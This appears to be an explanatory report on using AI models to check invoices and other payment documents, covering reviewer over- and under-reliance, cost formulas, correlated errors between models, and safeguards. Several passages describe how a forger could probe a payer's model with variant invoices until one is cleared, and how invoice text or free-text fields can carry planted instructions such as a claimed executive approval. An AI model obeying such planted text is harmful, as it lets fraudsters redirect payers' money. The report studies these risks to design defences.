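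In *Adding AI to the Org Chart?*, Krass quotes a manager whose company calls its AI agent Kevin. When there is an error, people at the company ask why Kevin made a mistake, which leaves out whoever approved Kevin's work.

The experiment also shows how readily people pass a decision along. In the comparison group, 98% of managers asked for another review when they could do so without penalty, and 45% did when they would be penalized for an unnecessary one. If a payer has several approvers, each may rely on the others. Suppose one careful person catches 80% of faults, but two people who rely on each other catch 50% each. If their misses are independent, the pair catches 75%, so adding the second person makes the check worse.

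Adding a model can make human reviewers less careful, just as adding a colleague can, but unlike a colleague, the model faces no consequences for a mistake. Personal liability, like that of a US certifying officer, encourages care, but it only helps if the officer can see enough of the file to act on a fault. The experts who reviewed the NeurIPS papers with invented citations may also have relied on one another, though the analysis of those papers can't establish this.

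### Auditors who discount AI advice

Research outside auditing has repeatedly found algorithm aversion, in which people give less weight to advice from a computer than to the same advice from a person. It can persist even after people see that the computer is more accurate.

*Complex Estimates and Auditor Reliance on Artificial Intelligence* tested this with 170 audit seniors, who had to judge whether a client bank had set aside enough money for bad loans. Evidence from their own firm indicated that it hadn't, and so had overstated its income. The researchers told some auditors that this evidence came from the firm's human specialists, and others that it came from the firm's AI system. They described its accuracy and reliability in the same words to both groups.

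They also varied how the bank had produced its estimate. In one version, loan officers and analysts used their judgement and various methods to value the collateral. In the other, the bank applied detailed market data uniformly, although it had chosen the data itself.

The auditors proposed smaller corrections when the contrary evidence came from the AI, but only if the bank's method looked systematic rather than openly based on judgement. A claimant could exploit this without forging anything, by applying an orderly method to selectively chosen data. If the lender's AI flags a borrower's polished valuation, the loan officer may side with the borrower.

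Some auditors may give less weight to AI because it threatens their standing. *What's Really Behind AI Aversion in Auditing?* (Peecher, Pietsch and colleagues, 2026) describes two experiments with highly experienced auditors, who tended to rank analytical thinking among their strongest skills and data analytics and IT among their weakest. They assessed a client's discount rate, the percentage used to convert future income into a present value. The rate was aggressive, and a valuation specialist always pointed this out. The researchers varied only how much the specialist had relied on AI.

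Before working on the case, the auditors wrote about either their weakest or their strongest professional skill. Those who wrote about their weakest skill gave the specialist's advice less weight when it relied heavily on AI, and they thought the specialist was less competent. Writing about their strongest skill removed this effect. In the second experiment, auditors who wrote about their strongest skill gave the AI-based advice more weight than those who wrote about something neutral.

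The advice was good in this case, so discounting it led auditors to accept the client's aggressive estimate. But the experiment doesn't show that a confidence-building exercise improves judgement in general, because the researchers gave auditors only good advice. An auditor who becomes more willing to accept AI-based advice might also accept bad advice. Both this study and the one on bank loans tested how auditors reacted to evidence that the researchers attributed to AI, but neither had them work with a language model.

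### When reviewers trust too much or too little

In a payment process, over-reliance on AI and aversion to it can both favour the claimant. In both experiments on aversion, the AI's advice was a warning, and auditors who discounted it moved towards the client's figure. An approver can similarly pay a claim after dismissing the model's objection, or after trusting a clearance too much because the model found nothing.

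Approvers probably accept clearances more readily than warnings because a clearance lets them finish the job, whereas a warning means more work and perhaps an argument with a supplier. Similarly, in the experiment on tool sophistication, auditors relied on the tool's reputation only when the partner wanted fewer objections. This is an inference from separate studies. A direct test would give the same reviewers both clearances and warnings from one model, with some of each wrong, and none of these studies did that.

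The reviewer's experience with the model should matter too. Barr-Pulliam, Brazel and colleagues (2020) found that auditors responded to an analytics tool's warnings with less professional scepticism when it raised false alarms more often. This is partly sensible, because a warning that is usually wrong deserves less attention. But reviewers using the models in Panda's test that flagged every sound statement would probably learn to ignore the rare correct flag as well.

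A reviewer who follows up a false alarm soon learns that the model was wrong, but one who approves a faulty invoice the model cleared may never find out, especially if the fault was a disguised misstatement. Over a few months, a model that misses a lot but seldom flags anything could therefore earn a better reputation than a more accurate one that flags too much.

The outcome also depends on competing evidence, such as the bank's systematic method, and on the reviewer's ability. In Dell'Acqua's study, experienced recruiters who stayed alert could improve on a weak AI, but a novice who overrides a good model may only add errors. A payer therefore can't fix the problem by telling everyone to trust the model more or less, since a loan officer who is right to doubt its reading of a 200-page file may be wrong to doubt its reading of a two-page invoice.

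Reviewers' stated attitudes are also weak evidence of how they treat files that an AI has cleared. In a survey by the audit software company Caseware, 88% of auditors agreed to some extent that AI tools risk undermining professional judgement, and 64% thought that professionals should always validate AI outputs they rely on, according to Accounting Today's *Auditors worry AI undermines professional judgment, trust*. An auditor who holds these opinions may still skim a cleared file an hour before a deadline.

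### More cancers found with AI

The best evidence that people and AI can do better together comes from medicine. In January 2026, Gommers and colleagues published in *The Lancet* the full results of a Swedish randomised trial of breast cancer screening with about 106,000 women. Normally, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the AI group, software marked suspicious areas and gave each examination a risk score, which determined whether one or two radiologists read it.

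Screening with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for two radiologists without it. The share missed was about a quarter lower, with no increase in false alarms. Cancers diagnosed between screenings were 12% less common, though that difference could be due to chance. In interim results, AI had reduced the radiologists' reading workload by 44%.

The trial measured how well the radiologists and the software performed together, not how carefully each radiologist looked. The radiologists may well have spent less time on examinations with low scores. If they did, the software's help outweighed the lost attention. A payer would hope for the same result, so evidence that reviewers have become less careful isn't enough to show that a model has made a process worse.

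Several features of the trial may be hard to reproduce in a finance department. A radiologist still looked at the images when the software gave a low score, whereas an approver may see only a few extracted fields and the word "cleared". The software also showed radiologists where to look, which helps them more than an overall verdict would. Dishonest claimants can learn what a payer's model misses, whereas tumours don't change their appearance in response to screening software. The trial also didn't test language models, since its software was built to read mammograms.

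### Payment approvers

None of these studies observed people approving real payments. Wiles and colleagues came closest, because the finance managers in their study reviewed budget documents they believed an AI had written, but no money depended on the outcome. The auditors, recruiters and radiologists did different work from an accounts clerk who has to approve many invoices by a deadline.

*Human + AI in Accounting*, a field study registered by researchers at MIT and Stanford, examines how generative AI affects accounting work, but not what approvers do after a clearance. *Generative AI and Professional Judgement*, by Chai, Nicholson and colleagues, reports early findings from a mid-sized British accounting practice. Staff there used generative AI as a "sparring partner" on structured, less risky tasks and left complex and risky ones largely to people. If payers divide the work the same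 way, most of the clearances approvers see will be for routine invoices, which they probably have the least reason to check again.

Payers may already have some of the missing data. Many approval systems record when someone opens a file, which attachments they view and when they approve it. A payer could compare these records before and after it introduced a model, using invoices of similar size from the same suppliers. The records would show whether approvers stopped opening receiving reports for invoices the model had cleared, but not whether they were right to stop.

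## What missed errors cost, for one check and for a chain

The approval process may improve even when the approver reads less closely, as long as the model catches enough of what the approver now overlooks. A payer can test this by calculating the cost of a single check, then adding a person or a second model to the calculation.

### The expected cost of one check

The calculation needs five quantities:

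- *p*, the base rate
- *r*, the checker's recall
- *f*, its false-alarm rate
- *L*, the average loss when the payer pays on a faulty document
- *c*, the cost of reviewing a flagged document

A document costs the payer *L* if it is faulty and the checker clears it, which has probability *p*(1 − *r*). It costs *c* if the checker flags it. The checker flags a faulty document with probability *pr* and raises a false alarm with probability (1 − *p*)*f*. The expected cost per document is therefore

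*p*(1 − *r*)*L* + *c*[*pr* + (1 − *p*)*f*]

The formula assumes that a reviewer stops every faulty payment the checker flags and releases every sound one. It leaves out the price of the model and the annoyance of suppliers whose payments are delayed.

In this example, 1% of 10,000 invoices are faulty, and the checker catches 80% of those. Each missed faulty invoice costs $20,000, and each review costs $30. The table compares two false-alarm rates with having no check.

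| | No check | 5% false alarms | 95% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed faults | 100 | 20 | 20 |
| Loss from misses | $2,000,000 | $400,000 | $400,000 |
| Reviews | 0 | 575 | 9,485 |
| Cost of reviews | $0 | $17,250 | $284,550 |
| Total cost | $2,000,000 | $417,250 | $684,550 |
| Faulty share of cleared invoices | 1% | 0.21% | 3.9% |

With 5% false alarms, the checker clears 9,425 invoices, of which 20 (0.21%) are faulty. Misses account for 96% of the total cost, so this payer should care much more about recall than about reviewers' time. An extra percentage point of recall saves almost $20,000, while an extra point of false alarms costs about $3,000. For expense claims with an average loss of $300, the extra point of recall would save only $270, so the payer should worry more about false alarms.

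If a checker flags 95% of sound invoices but only 80% of faulty ones, an invoice it clears is almost four times as likely to be faulty as an unchecked one. Several models in Panda's test of financial statements had false-alarm rates this high, but they missed almost nothing, so their rare clearances would have been more reliable than this checker's.

The formula probably understates the cost of so many false alarms. Only one flag in 119 is correct, and a reviewer who has released 118 sound invoices in a row may not read the next one carefully. If reviewers let through half of the 80 faulty invoices that the model flagged, the payer would lose another $800,000, nearly three times the total cost of the reviews.

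A payer could also skip the model and have someone read all 10,000 invoices for $300,000. If readers never missed a fault, this would be the cheapest option in the example. If they caught 70% of faults, the ones they missed would cost another $600,000, and the model with 5% false alarms would be cheaper.

### A few large misses

*L* is an average, so a few large losses can raise it far above the median. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners' *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) covers 2,402 frauds that people committed against their own employers. The average loss was $1,457,000, while the median was $104,000. Both figures are higher than for a typical fraud, because each investigator surveyed described the largest case they had recently worked on.

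Suppose two of the 100 faulty invoices are for $500,000 and the other 98 are for $10,000, which keeps the average close to $20,000. A checker with 80% recall misses 20 of them. If it catches both large ones, the misses cost $200,000, and if it misses both, they cost $1,180,000. Measured by value, recall is about 90% in the first case and 40% in the second. A payer who multiplies the number of misses by the average loss assumes the checker does equally well on large and small invoices. That may not be true if the large ones come with longer files.

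### Reported losses and recoveries

There seem to be no official statistics on payments that went wrong after a model cleared a document. The nearest figures cover payment fraud in general, especially cases where a criminal poses as a supplier or executive and gets a company to send money to the wrong account.

Victims in the United States reported 24,768 cases of business email compromise to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center in 2025, according to the *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026). Their losses averaged about $123,000 per complaint and totaled $3.05 billion, up from $2.77 billion in 2024.

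The FBI also has a team that asks banks to freeze stolen money. In 2025 it handled 3,900 incidents of various kinds, in which criminals tried to steal $1.16 billion. Banks froze $679 million, or 58%. Frozen money is not necessarily returned, and the team handled only a small share of all complaints, so 58% is not a recovery rate for payment fraud in general.

Speed and luck both affect whether a mistaken payment can be recovered. In April 2025, an Oregon city government sent more than $6 million to a criminal's account. Its bank was able to recall the transfer because the FBI had had the receiving account frozen the month before over another fraud.

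British figures show more directly how much money victims get back. *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026), from the banking trade body UK Finance, covers invoice and mandate scams, in which a criminal redirects a payment meant for a genuine payee. In 2025, victims lost £41.3 million in 2,305 cases and got back 48%. Victims with business accounts lost £28.0 million in 1,217 cases, about £23,000 each, and got back £10.6 million, or 38%. Those with personal accounts got back 71%. Total losses have fallen from £68.8 million in 2020, so invoice scams are not growing everywhere.

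AFP's *Over 75% of US Firms Experienced Payments Fraud in 2025* (2026) reports a survey of 465 corporate treasury staff by the Association for Financial Professionals. Among organisations that experienced attempted or actual fraud, 26% named invoice fraud as a source, according to the survey highlights (AFP, 2026). About 30% recovered more than three quarters of the lost funds, while 20% recovered nothing. One respondent described a scammer who took over a supplier's mailbox and sent fake invoices, which the company processed "in the normal way with all approval steps".

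Recovery was much worse in the insider frauds that ACFE studied, where 56% of organisations recovered nothing, 29% recovered part of the loss and 15% recovered all of it. One likely reason is that a typical insider fraud went undetected for 12 months, whereas a supplier whose payment went to a criminal will soon ask where the money is.

A payer can use figures like these to reduce *L*. If it recovered 38% of every loss, as British businesses did, the 20 misses in the example would cost $248,000 instead of $400,000. But recovery figures cover only discovered frauds, and a payer recovers nothing from a fake dinner receipt or an inflated progress report that nobody questions. So a disguised misstatement will probably cost the payer a larger share of its face value than a redirected payment does. An honest supplier who billed for four chairs too many, by contrast, will normally refund the $1,000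 once someone points out the error.

### Adding a human approver

Now add a person. Let *h* be the share of faulty documents that an approver catches when working alone. With a model in front, the approver receives the files the model cleared and catches a share *h*′ of the faults that remain. If every fault the model flags is stopped, the chain misses (1 − *r*)(1 − *h*′) of all faults. It misses fewer than the approver alone only if

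(1 − *r*)(1 − *h*′) < 1 − *h*

Suppose the approver alone catches 70% of faults and misses 30%. With a model that has 80% recall, the chain misses at most 20%, even if the approver stops reading cleared files and *h*′ falls to zero. Any model with higher recall than the approver reduces misses even in that case.

If an approver alone would catch 70 of 100 faults, adding a model with 4% recall helps only if the approver stays almost as careful as before. GPT-5.5 flagged roughly that share of the misleading passages in AuditFraudBench, which had no honest passages for comparison. The model would catch 4 faults, so the approver would have to catch more than 66 of the other 96, or 68.75%, for the chain to do better than the approver alone. A fall in the approver's catch rate from 70% to 68% would make the process worse, and few payers could measure a change that small. With a model that has 50%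 recall, the approver's rate could fall to 40% before the chain stopped doing better.

An approver can fall short of *h* without becoming less careful. If the approver would have caught all four of the faults that the model catches, they will catch 66 of the remaining 96 with the same care. The model then adds nothing to the total caught, and any loss of attention leaves more faults undetected than before.

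The condition counts misses but does not include the approver's time. A payer might accept slightly more misses to free approvers for other work, but at $20,000 per miss and $30 per reading, one extra miss costs about as much as having approvers read 667 invoices.

### Fewer clerical errors, more fraud

Payers usually receive more than one kind of faulty invoice. Suppose 80 of the 100 faulty invoices contain clerical errors that would cost $5,000 each and the other 20 are disguised frauds that would cost $80,000 each, so the average loss is still $20,000. The model catches 80% of the errors and 4% of the frauds. An approver working alone would catch 70% of each kind, but catches only 40% of each once the model has cleared an invoice.

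| | Submitted | Missed by approver alone | Missed by model and approver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clerical errors | 80 | 24 | 9.6 |
| Disguised frauds | 20 | 6 | 11.5 |
| All faults | 100 | 30 | 21.1 |
| Loss | $2,000,000 | $600,000 | $969,600 |

The model cuts total misses by 30%, yet the payer loses 62% more money because nearly twice as many frauds get through. The condition on diligence gives the wrong answer here if the payer applies it to the average. The model's overall recall of 65% is high enough to make the chain look better, even with an approver who catches only 40% of the faults the model misses. The payer has to apply the condition to each kind of fault separately, preferably by value.

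The payer might not notice the problem for a long time. Clerical errors tend to surface when a supplier or an auditor reconciles the accounts, so the finance department would get fewer complaints, while the additional frauds would mostly stay hidden.

An approver who catches 70% of disguised frauds is probably unusual, given how experienced auditors have done in experiments. If the approver caught only 20% alone, and this fell in the same proportion to about 11% with the model, the number of missed frauds would rise only from 16 to 17. The saving on clerical errors would then almost exactly offset the extra fraud. A payer therefore loses less from approvers' inattention if they were already bad at finding fraud.

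### When two checkers miss the same files

A payer might add a second model instead of relying on the approver. Suppose the first model misses 20% of faulty files, the second misses 30%, and a flag from either one stops the payment. Together they miss 6% of faulty files (20% × 30%) only if the second model is just as likely to miss a faulty file that the first one missed as one that the first one caught.

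Of 100 faulty files, the first model misses 20 and the second misses 30. If no file is on both lists, the pair catches every fault. If all 20 of the first model's misses are among the second's 30, the pair misses 20, and the second model adds only false alarms. The pair's miss rate can therefore be anywhere from 0% to 20%. In general, for miss rates *a* and *b*, it lies between the larger of 0 and *a* + *b* − 1 and the smaller of *a* and *b*. At $20,000 per miss, the pair's misses cost between $0 and $400,000. Multiplying the two miss rates, which assumes the models miss files independently, gives 6 misses, or $120,000.

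Checkers in a chain are likely to miss some of the same errors. A smudged scan is hard for any reader, and if two models both work from extracted fields, neither can check a line that the extraction left out. Checkers that have only the file will all miss a fault that lies outside it, such as a delivery that never happened. A second check can still help, as it did in Litvak's test of psychology papers, although every system in that test missed the same seven omissions.

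### Measured overlap between language models

Researchers have measured how often language models make mistakes together, though mostly on tasks other than checking documents. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), the first large study, compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often, even when different companies had built them. Those models are now old, but later studies have found similar patterns.

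In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge how two sentences relate, for example whether one follows from the other or contradicts it. Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer. Each model was wrong on roughly 28% to 36% of the 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, all nine would almost never have been wrong on the same item, but this happened on 51 items. Reasonable people may disagree about some of these, but difficulty, as measured by human disagreement, explained only a small part of the overlap in errors.

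The usual way to summarise such results is with the correlation *ρ* between two checkers' errors, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means that they always err together. A panel of *n* equally correlated models is worth about

*n* ÷ [1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*]

independent ones. For Kohli's panel, *ρ* averaged 0.39, so nine models were worth 2.2. Taking the majority vote of all nine gave 72.0% accuracy, while the best single model scored 71.8%.

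Stronger models' errors may overlap even more. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked models which of two answers was better. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. Error correlations between leading models and small open ones averaged only 0.07.

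If two checkers have miss rates *a* and *b*, and their misses have correlation *ρ*, the share that both miss is *ab* + *ρ*√[*a*(1 − *a*)*b*(1 − *b*)]. With miss rates of 20% and 30%, a correlation of 0.07 gives 7%, close to the 6% expected if the misses were independent. A correlation of 0.56 gives 16%, so the second model would catch only about a fifth of what the first one missed. These figures are illustrative, because choosing the better answer is a different task from finding a false invoice, and the correlation for invoices could be higher or lower.

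The most relevant recent result may be from *FinGREAT* (2026), which tested models on classifying passages from company filings. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each misclassified 35 of 483 passages, and 27 of those passages were the same, where chance would give two or three. So when one model was wrong, the other was also wrong 77% of the time, although they come from competing companies. The study doesn't establish whether this is because the models had similar training or because the passages were ambiguous. The errors were also misclassifications rather than missed faults. Still, a payer who buys both models to check financial documents shouldn't expect the two checks to be very independent.

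In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), one review from each of two models found 85 of 150 known errors (57%), while two reviews by the same model found 64 (43%). Overlap between the two models' findings reduced the benefit. Both models found 35 of the errors, so their separate recalls added up to 80%. Two independent checkers with that total would together have found at least 64%.

Combining different kinds of checkers could reduce the overlap in their errors, though it doesn't always. In *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research* (2026), RoBERTa, an older kind of language model, misclassified a noticeably different set of documents from the newer models. But in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of a different type of automated judge.

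A different kind of checker can also raise many false alarms. *AMLworld-Compact* (2026) tested two models on detecting illicit transactions: a conventional statistical model, which caught 57% of them, and GPT-OSS-120B, an open language model. Among the transactions that the conventional model cleared, the language model flagged 410 illicit ones and 2,064 harmless ones, so about one in six of these flags was correct. If a miss costs $20,000 and a review costs $30, those flags would be well worth reviewing. However, the share of correct flags would be lower in real use, because the researchers selected a sample with relatively many illicit transactions.

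Pairing two models produces more false alarms if they flag different sound files. In *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* (2026), models searching computer logs for signs of an intrusion rarely raised the same false alarm. If two invoice checkers behaved this way and each had a false-alarm rate of 5%, together they would flag nearly 10% of sound invoices. If they also missed mostly the same errors, the payer would have almost twice as many reviews for a small gain in recall. In Panda's test, the false alarms overlapped almost completely because seven models flagged every sound statement. A payer therefore can't assume either pattern without testing the pair on its own documents.

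### Whether cheating pays

So far the base rate has been fixed, but dishonest claimants can respond to the checks. Suppose a claimant would gain *G* from a false claim that succeeds and lose *F* if the payer catches it, and the chain catches such claims with probability *d*. Cheating pays on average if (1 − *d*)*G* is greater than *dF*, or equivalently if

*d* < *G* ÷ (*G* + *F*)

The supplier who bills for four missing chairs gains $1,000 if nobody notices. If the payer only asks for a corrected invoice when it does notice, *F* is zero, and cheating is profitable on average at any detection rate below 100%. If the payer would drop the supplier, and that business is worth $9,000 to the supplier, cheating is profitable on average only when the payer catches fewer than one false bill in ten. Many suppliers would never cheat, and those who would probably don't know their exact odds of being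 caught. But the calculation suggests that a payer can't deter fraud just by refusing the false claims it finds.

A less careful approver also makes fraud harder to deter. In the earlier example, the approver alone caught 70% of disguised frauds, while the model and the distracted approver together caught 42%. To make an $80,000 fraud unprofitable, the penalty must exceed about $34,000 with the approver alone and $109,000 with the model and the distracted approver. If claimants noticed the change and submitted 40 disguised frauds instead of 20, the chain would miss 23 of them, at a cost of $1.8 million, even though the model's recall would be the same as when the payer tested it.

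Real penalties are far from certain. In ACFE's cases, organisations referred 54% to the police, and 72% of those referrals led to a conviction, so only about 39% of the frauds ended in a conviction. Among the organisations that didn't refer a case, 35% gave fear of bad publicity as a reason. The people in these cases were employees whom an investigation had already identified. An outside supplier can also call an inflated quantity a typing error, which lowers *F* even when the payer catches the inflated quantity.

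Claimants can also lower *d* if they have access to the model the payer uses. A forger could produce ten versions of an invoice, run each one through the model, and submit one that it clears. If each version had an independent 20% chance of passing, there would be an 89% chance that at least one passed. The true figure would be lower because the versions would be similar, so their results wouldn't be independent. But the forger might not need to know which model the payer uses. If leading models tend to make the same mistakes, an invoice that gets past one has a better than average chance of getting past the others.

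## Safeguards between the check and the payment

After the model clears a forged invoice, other safeguards can still stop the payment. A program that looks up the invoice number or a clerk who phones the real supplier checks the invoice differently from the model, so whatever got the forgery past the model may not work on them. But every safeguard takes time or money, and each has gaps.

### Fixed rules beside the model

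An ordinary program can check anything that doesn't require judgement, such as whether the lines add up, whether the payer has already paid this invoice number, and whether the bank account is the one on file. It costs almost nothing to run, and no wording in the invoice can change its result. But it checks only what someone has programmed it to check, which is why Panda's fixed rules caught only about half of the errors in financial statements.

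*Hybrid AI Patterns* (Handschuh, Wiegand and Raichle, 2026) reports one of the few tests of rules and a model working together on invoices. A team at a hackathon, a short programming contest, built a payment agent on Apertus, a small open model, and tested it on 500 synthetic invoices, 300 of which it should have refused to pay. In the combined version, the agent paid only if both the model and the code checks approved, and a missing or unreadable answer from the model counted as a refusal. The table gives the number of bad invoices paid in this set and in another that the team ran blind before adding some of its later checks.

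| Who had to approve | Main set (300 bad invoices) | Blind set (600 bad invoices) |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 178 (59%) | 337 (56%) |
| Code checks alone | 89 (30%) | 174 (29%) |
| Both | 0 | 29 (5%) |

If the model and the code had missed bad invoices independently, the combined agent would have paid about 53 of them in the main set and 98 in the blind set. It paid far fewer, so the two mostly missed different invoices, unlike pairs of leading language models. The combined agent also held 7 of the 200 legitimate invoices, while the model alone held 2.

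The 5% is probably a better guide than zero to how the agent would handle unfamiliar invoices. Even that figure comes from the team's own files, and Handschuh and colleagues did not rerun the test to check them. A stronger model would presumably miss far fewer than 59% on its own, so the rules would add less.

The result also depends on what happens when the model fails to answer. At the same hackathon, one system recorded an unreachable model as a "yes", and another recorded an unreadable reply as "clean". Either mistake would let an outage remove the model's check without anyone noticing.

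Adding rule-based checks doesn't improve every model's results. *A decision-basis contract for auditable LLM-assisted medical billing verification* (Hölter, Geis and colleagues, 2026) tested four open models on 36 invented medical billing cases. In one version, the model did the whole job in a single request. In the other, a program checked the fee catalogue, quantity limits and forbidden combinations of services, while the model only judged whether the notes supported each item and had to support each judgement with an exact quotation.

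With the program, MedGemma 27B wrongly accepted 5 cases instead of 14. But Gemma 4 31B, which wrongly accepted none with or without it, got 28 outcomes right instead of 35. The program discarded some models' correct judgements because they lacked a valid quotation. For a payer, holding back a sound bill is usually a better mistake than paying a bad one, because a person can still release the sound bill the next day.

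### Rules that a model writes

Someone has to write these rules and update them when policies change. A model can draft them as code, provided the payer tests the code on example cases and a person approves it. The same code then runs on every invoice.

Handschuh and colleagues had a model write a rule for the policy that claims above 500 francs need a receipt. In all five runs, the final rule passed six test cases the model hadn't seen, though in two runs the model first had to fix a syntax mistake. Given the same faulty drafts, the model fixed the mistake on its first try in 5 of 10 runs when the error message only named the missing symbol, and in all 10 when the message explained the fix.

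A rule can pass its tests and still be wrong. Suppose the policy requires a second approver above $5,000, and the model writes a rule that compares the amount with 5,000 but ignores the currency. An invoice for £4,900, which is worth more than $5,000, would go through with one approver. If no test case used a foreign currency, the tests wouldn't reveal the error, and it would recur on every such invoice.

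Asking a model to look for gaps in the rules may not help much. In another test by Handschuh and colleagues, models that reviewed sets of 64 rules noticed a missing rule in only 3 of 10 reviews. Models have similar trouble with information missing from a report.

*LAVA* (2026), a framework for auditing financial documents, has a model write formulas and a Python program calculate the results. A second model compares each formula with the rule it is meant to implement, and if they don't match, the first model tries again. Calculating in Python avoids arithmetic errors, but both models can misread the same rule, and a correct formula still gives a wrong answer if the extracted figures are wrong.

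Forgery checks are harder to write. In *Generation of Programmatic Rules for Document Forgery Detection Using Large Language Models*, Schmidberger, Eberhardinger and colleagues (2025) trained small open models to write Python checks for a system that examines passports, licences and similar documents. A check might require that a German driving licence from certain years be plastic. The best versions wrote an exactly correct check in only 26% to 30% of attempts. The models had just 8 billion parameters, so a current large model would probably do much better. The small models would also need retraining as new information about forgeries came in. But an expert can read the code to see exactly what a check tests before anyone relies on it.

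### Confirming the payee and the claim

Neither a rule nor a model can determine from an invoice whether a new bank account belongs to the supplier. The payer needs independent confirmation, which means checking the claim through a source or channel that the claimant did not supply.

The UK's Confirmation of Payee service compares the name the payer enters with the name on the receiving account. It covers more than 99% of transfers on Faster Payments, the country's instant payment system (Payment Systems Regulator, *Fraud prevention is key during International Fraud Awareness Week*). Banks and other firms were making over 2.7 million checks a day by the end of 2025 (*Pay.UK publishes 2025 Annual Report*).

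*Confirmation of Payee* (Green and Abbott, 2025) covers eight Scottish public sector customers, which had made 15,578 Confirmation of Payee checks. Green and Abbott work for the government service that provides the checks. About 10% of the checks in 2025 found no match, and in 12% of those mismatches the account didn't exist. Green and Abbott estimate that about 5% of all checks should lead to a fraud inquiry, but they don't report how many turned out to be fraud. One customer had no returned payments from August to December 2024, after it began checking all new details, but a returned payment is usually a clerical problem rather than a fraud.

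If a payer sets up or changes 500 supplier accounts a year, a 10% mismatch rate means 50 inquiries, which is manageable. An honest supplier may fail the check because it trades under a name other than the one on its account.

UK Finance counted 4,721 invoice and mandate scams in 2020 and 2,305 in 2025, which is consistent with an effect on redirected payments. Other measures may have contributed to the drop. Frontier Economics' *Payment scam policies reduce fraud and improve consumer protection* estimates that losses from payment scams fell by about 21% after a reimbursement rule took effect in October 2024. But two thirds of the drop in invoice and mandate scams had happened by 2023, so that rule can't explain most of it.

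Purchase scams, in which the victim pays for goods or services that never arrive, cost £51.1 million in 2020 and a record £118.1 million in 2025. In these cases, the money goes to the person the victim meant to pay, so the name on the account may well match, and if it does, Confirmation of Payee won't flag the payment. It can't detect a real supplier's inflated bill either.

A phone call can catch some problems that a name check can't, such as an account that a criminal has opened in the supplier's name. The clerk should take the number from the contract or the payer's own records, because a forger also chooses the number printed on the invoice. Wu and colleagues, in their review of synthetic images, mention a scheme against the Italian wealth manager Fideuram that combined clones of executives' voices with impersonated message threads. A call that confirms a message may come from the same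 criminal, so the payer should be the one to call.

The payer can confirm other claims, such as the price of a hotel room, in the same way. Confirmation helps only if the person who answers knows the fact and has no reason to lie. A laboratory can confirm that it crushed three concrete samples, but not which floor they came from.

At 15 minutes a call, confirming 500 account changes takes 125 hours a year, while calling about all 10,000 invoices would take 2,500 hours. Most payers will therefore have to limit calls to account changes, large amounts and anything that looks odd.

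### Signed and structured invoices

A structured invoice arrives as labelled data instead of a page, so no model has to extract the amounts. This avoids extraction errors such as invented tax lines and lets the payer's rules run on the supplier's own figures. Free-text fields can still carry hidden instructions. If the supplier also sends a PDF for people to read, the payer's software should compare the two versions because they may differ.

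A digital signature reveals whether an invoice has been changed. The supplier's software uses a secret key to calculate a code from the invoice, and the payer's software checks the code with a matching public key. If a criminal intercepts the invoice and changes the account number, the code no longer matches the invoice. The payer has to get the public key from a trustworthy source, because a forger can sign a fake invoice with their own key.

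A valid signature shows which key signed the invoice and that nobody has altered it since. A supplier can still sign a bill for 40 chairs after shipping 36, and a criminal who breaks into the supplier's invoicing system can sign any invoice. Wu and colleagues recommend signed transaction logs for financial documents, along with callbacks and approval by several people, but don't compare how well these controls work.

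The main difficulty with signed invoices is getting every supplier to take part. If the payer accepts unsigned invoices from small firms, a forger can send an unsigned one. The payer can reduce this problem by recording which suppliers normally sign and holding any unsigned invoice in their names. There seem to be no public figures on how much payment fraud signed invoices prevent.

### Site visits

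Someone who visits the warehouse can see whether it has a floor and drill out a sample to test the concrete. A visit is the best of these safeguards for catching a tidy progress report about work that nobody did. It is less useful for work that is already hidden, such as pipes under the concrete, and the visitor may be careless or take a bribe.

Visits are expensive, but the payer doesn't need one at every milestone. Suppose a builder would save $60,000 by pouring weak concrete and would lose $340,000 if the payer found out. By the formula for whether cheating pays, cheating is profitable on average only if the chance of getting caught is below 15%. If a visit detects weak concrete 80% of the time, visiting one randomly chosen site in five gives a 16% chance of catching it, just enough to make cheating unprofitable. At $2,000 a visit, this costs an average of $400 per milestone. The builder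 must not know in advance which sites the payer will visit.

Photographs are a cheap but weak substitute. Some image models can keep the same people and objects consistent across a series of images, so ten pictures that agree may all be fake. Wu and colleagues therefore warn against treating such agreement as independent corroboration. An inspector could direct the camera on a live video call, which would be harder to fake, though the builder could still show a different site.

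### Limits on automatic payment

A payer can require a person to approve any payment above a certain amount, even where the law doesn't. The sample program in *Hybrid AI Patterns* holds any payment above 5,000. One of its test payments is for 8,400, with a note claiming that the chief executive approved it by phone and that nobody should call back. The payment would stay on hold even if the model accepted the note as true.

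A limit reduces the damage from a miss but doesn't make the model more accurate. In the earlier example, a model that missed 20 of 100 faulty invoices, including both of the $500,000 ones, cost the payer $1,180,000. If an approver read every invoice above $100,000 and caught 70% of the faulty ones, the expected loss would fall to $480,000. If 100 of the payer's 10,000 invoices were above the limit, reading them would cost $3,000 at $30 each.

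A supplier can split a bill to stay under the limit for automatic payment, so the payer should also limit the total it pays each supplier automatically in a month. It should always require a person to approve the first payment to a new account, because that is when a redirected payment causes a loss.

The payer also has to make sure the transfer matches what the person approved. *A Novel Hierarchical Multi-Agent System for Payments Using LLMs* (2026) describes agents that pause for a user to enter payment details, run fixed checks on the entry, and store it separately from any text the model generates. The model therefore can't mistype or invent a card number. This doesn't help if the person enters or approves the wrong details.

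### A first judgement without the model

Under these limits, a person approves large payments but may skim an invoice because the model has cleared it. One way to prevent this is to have approvers read the file and record whether they would pay before they see the model's result.

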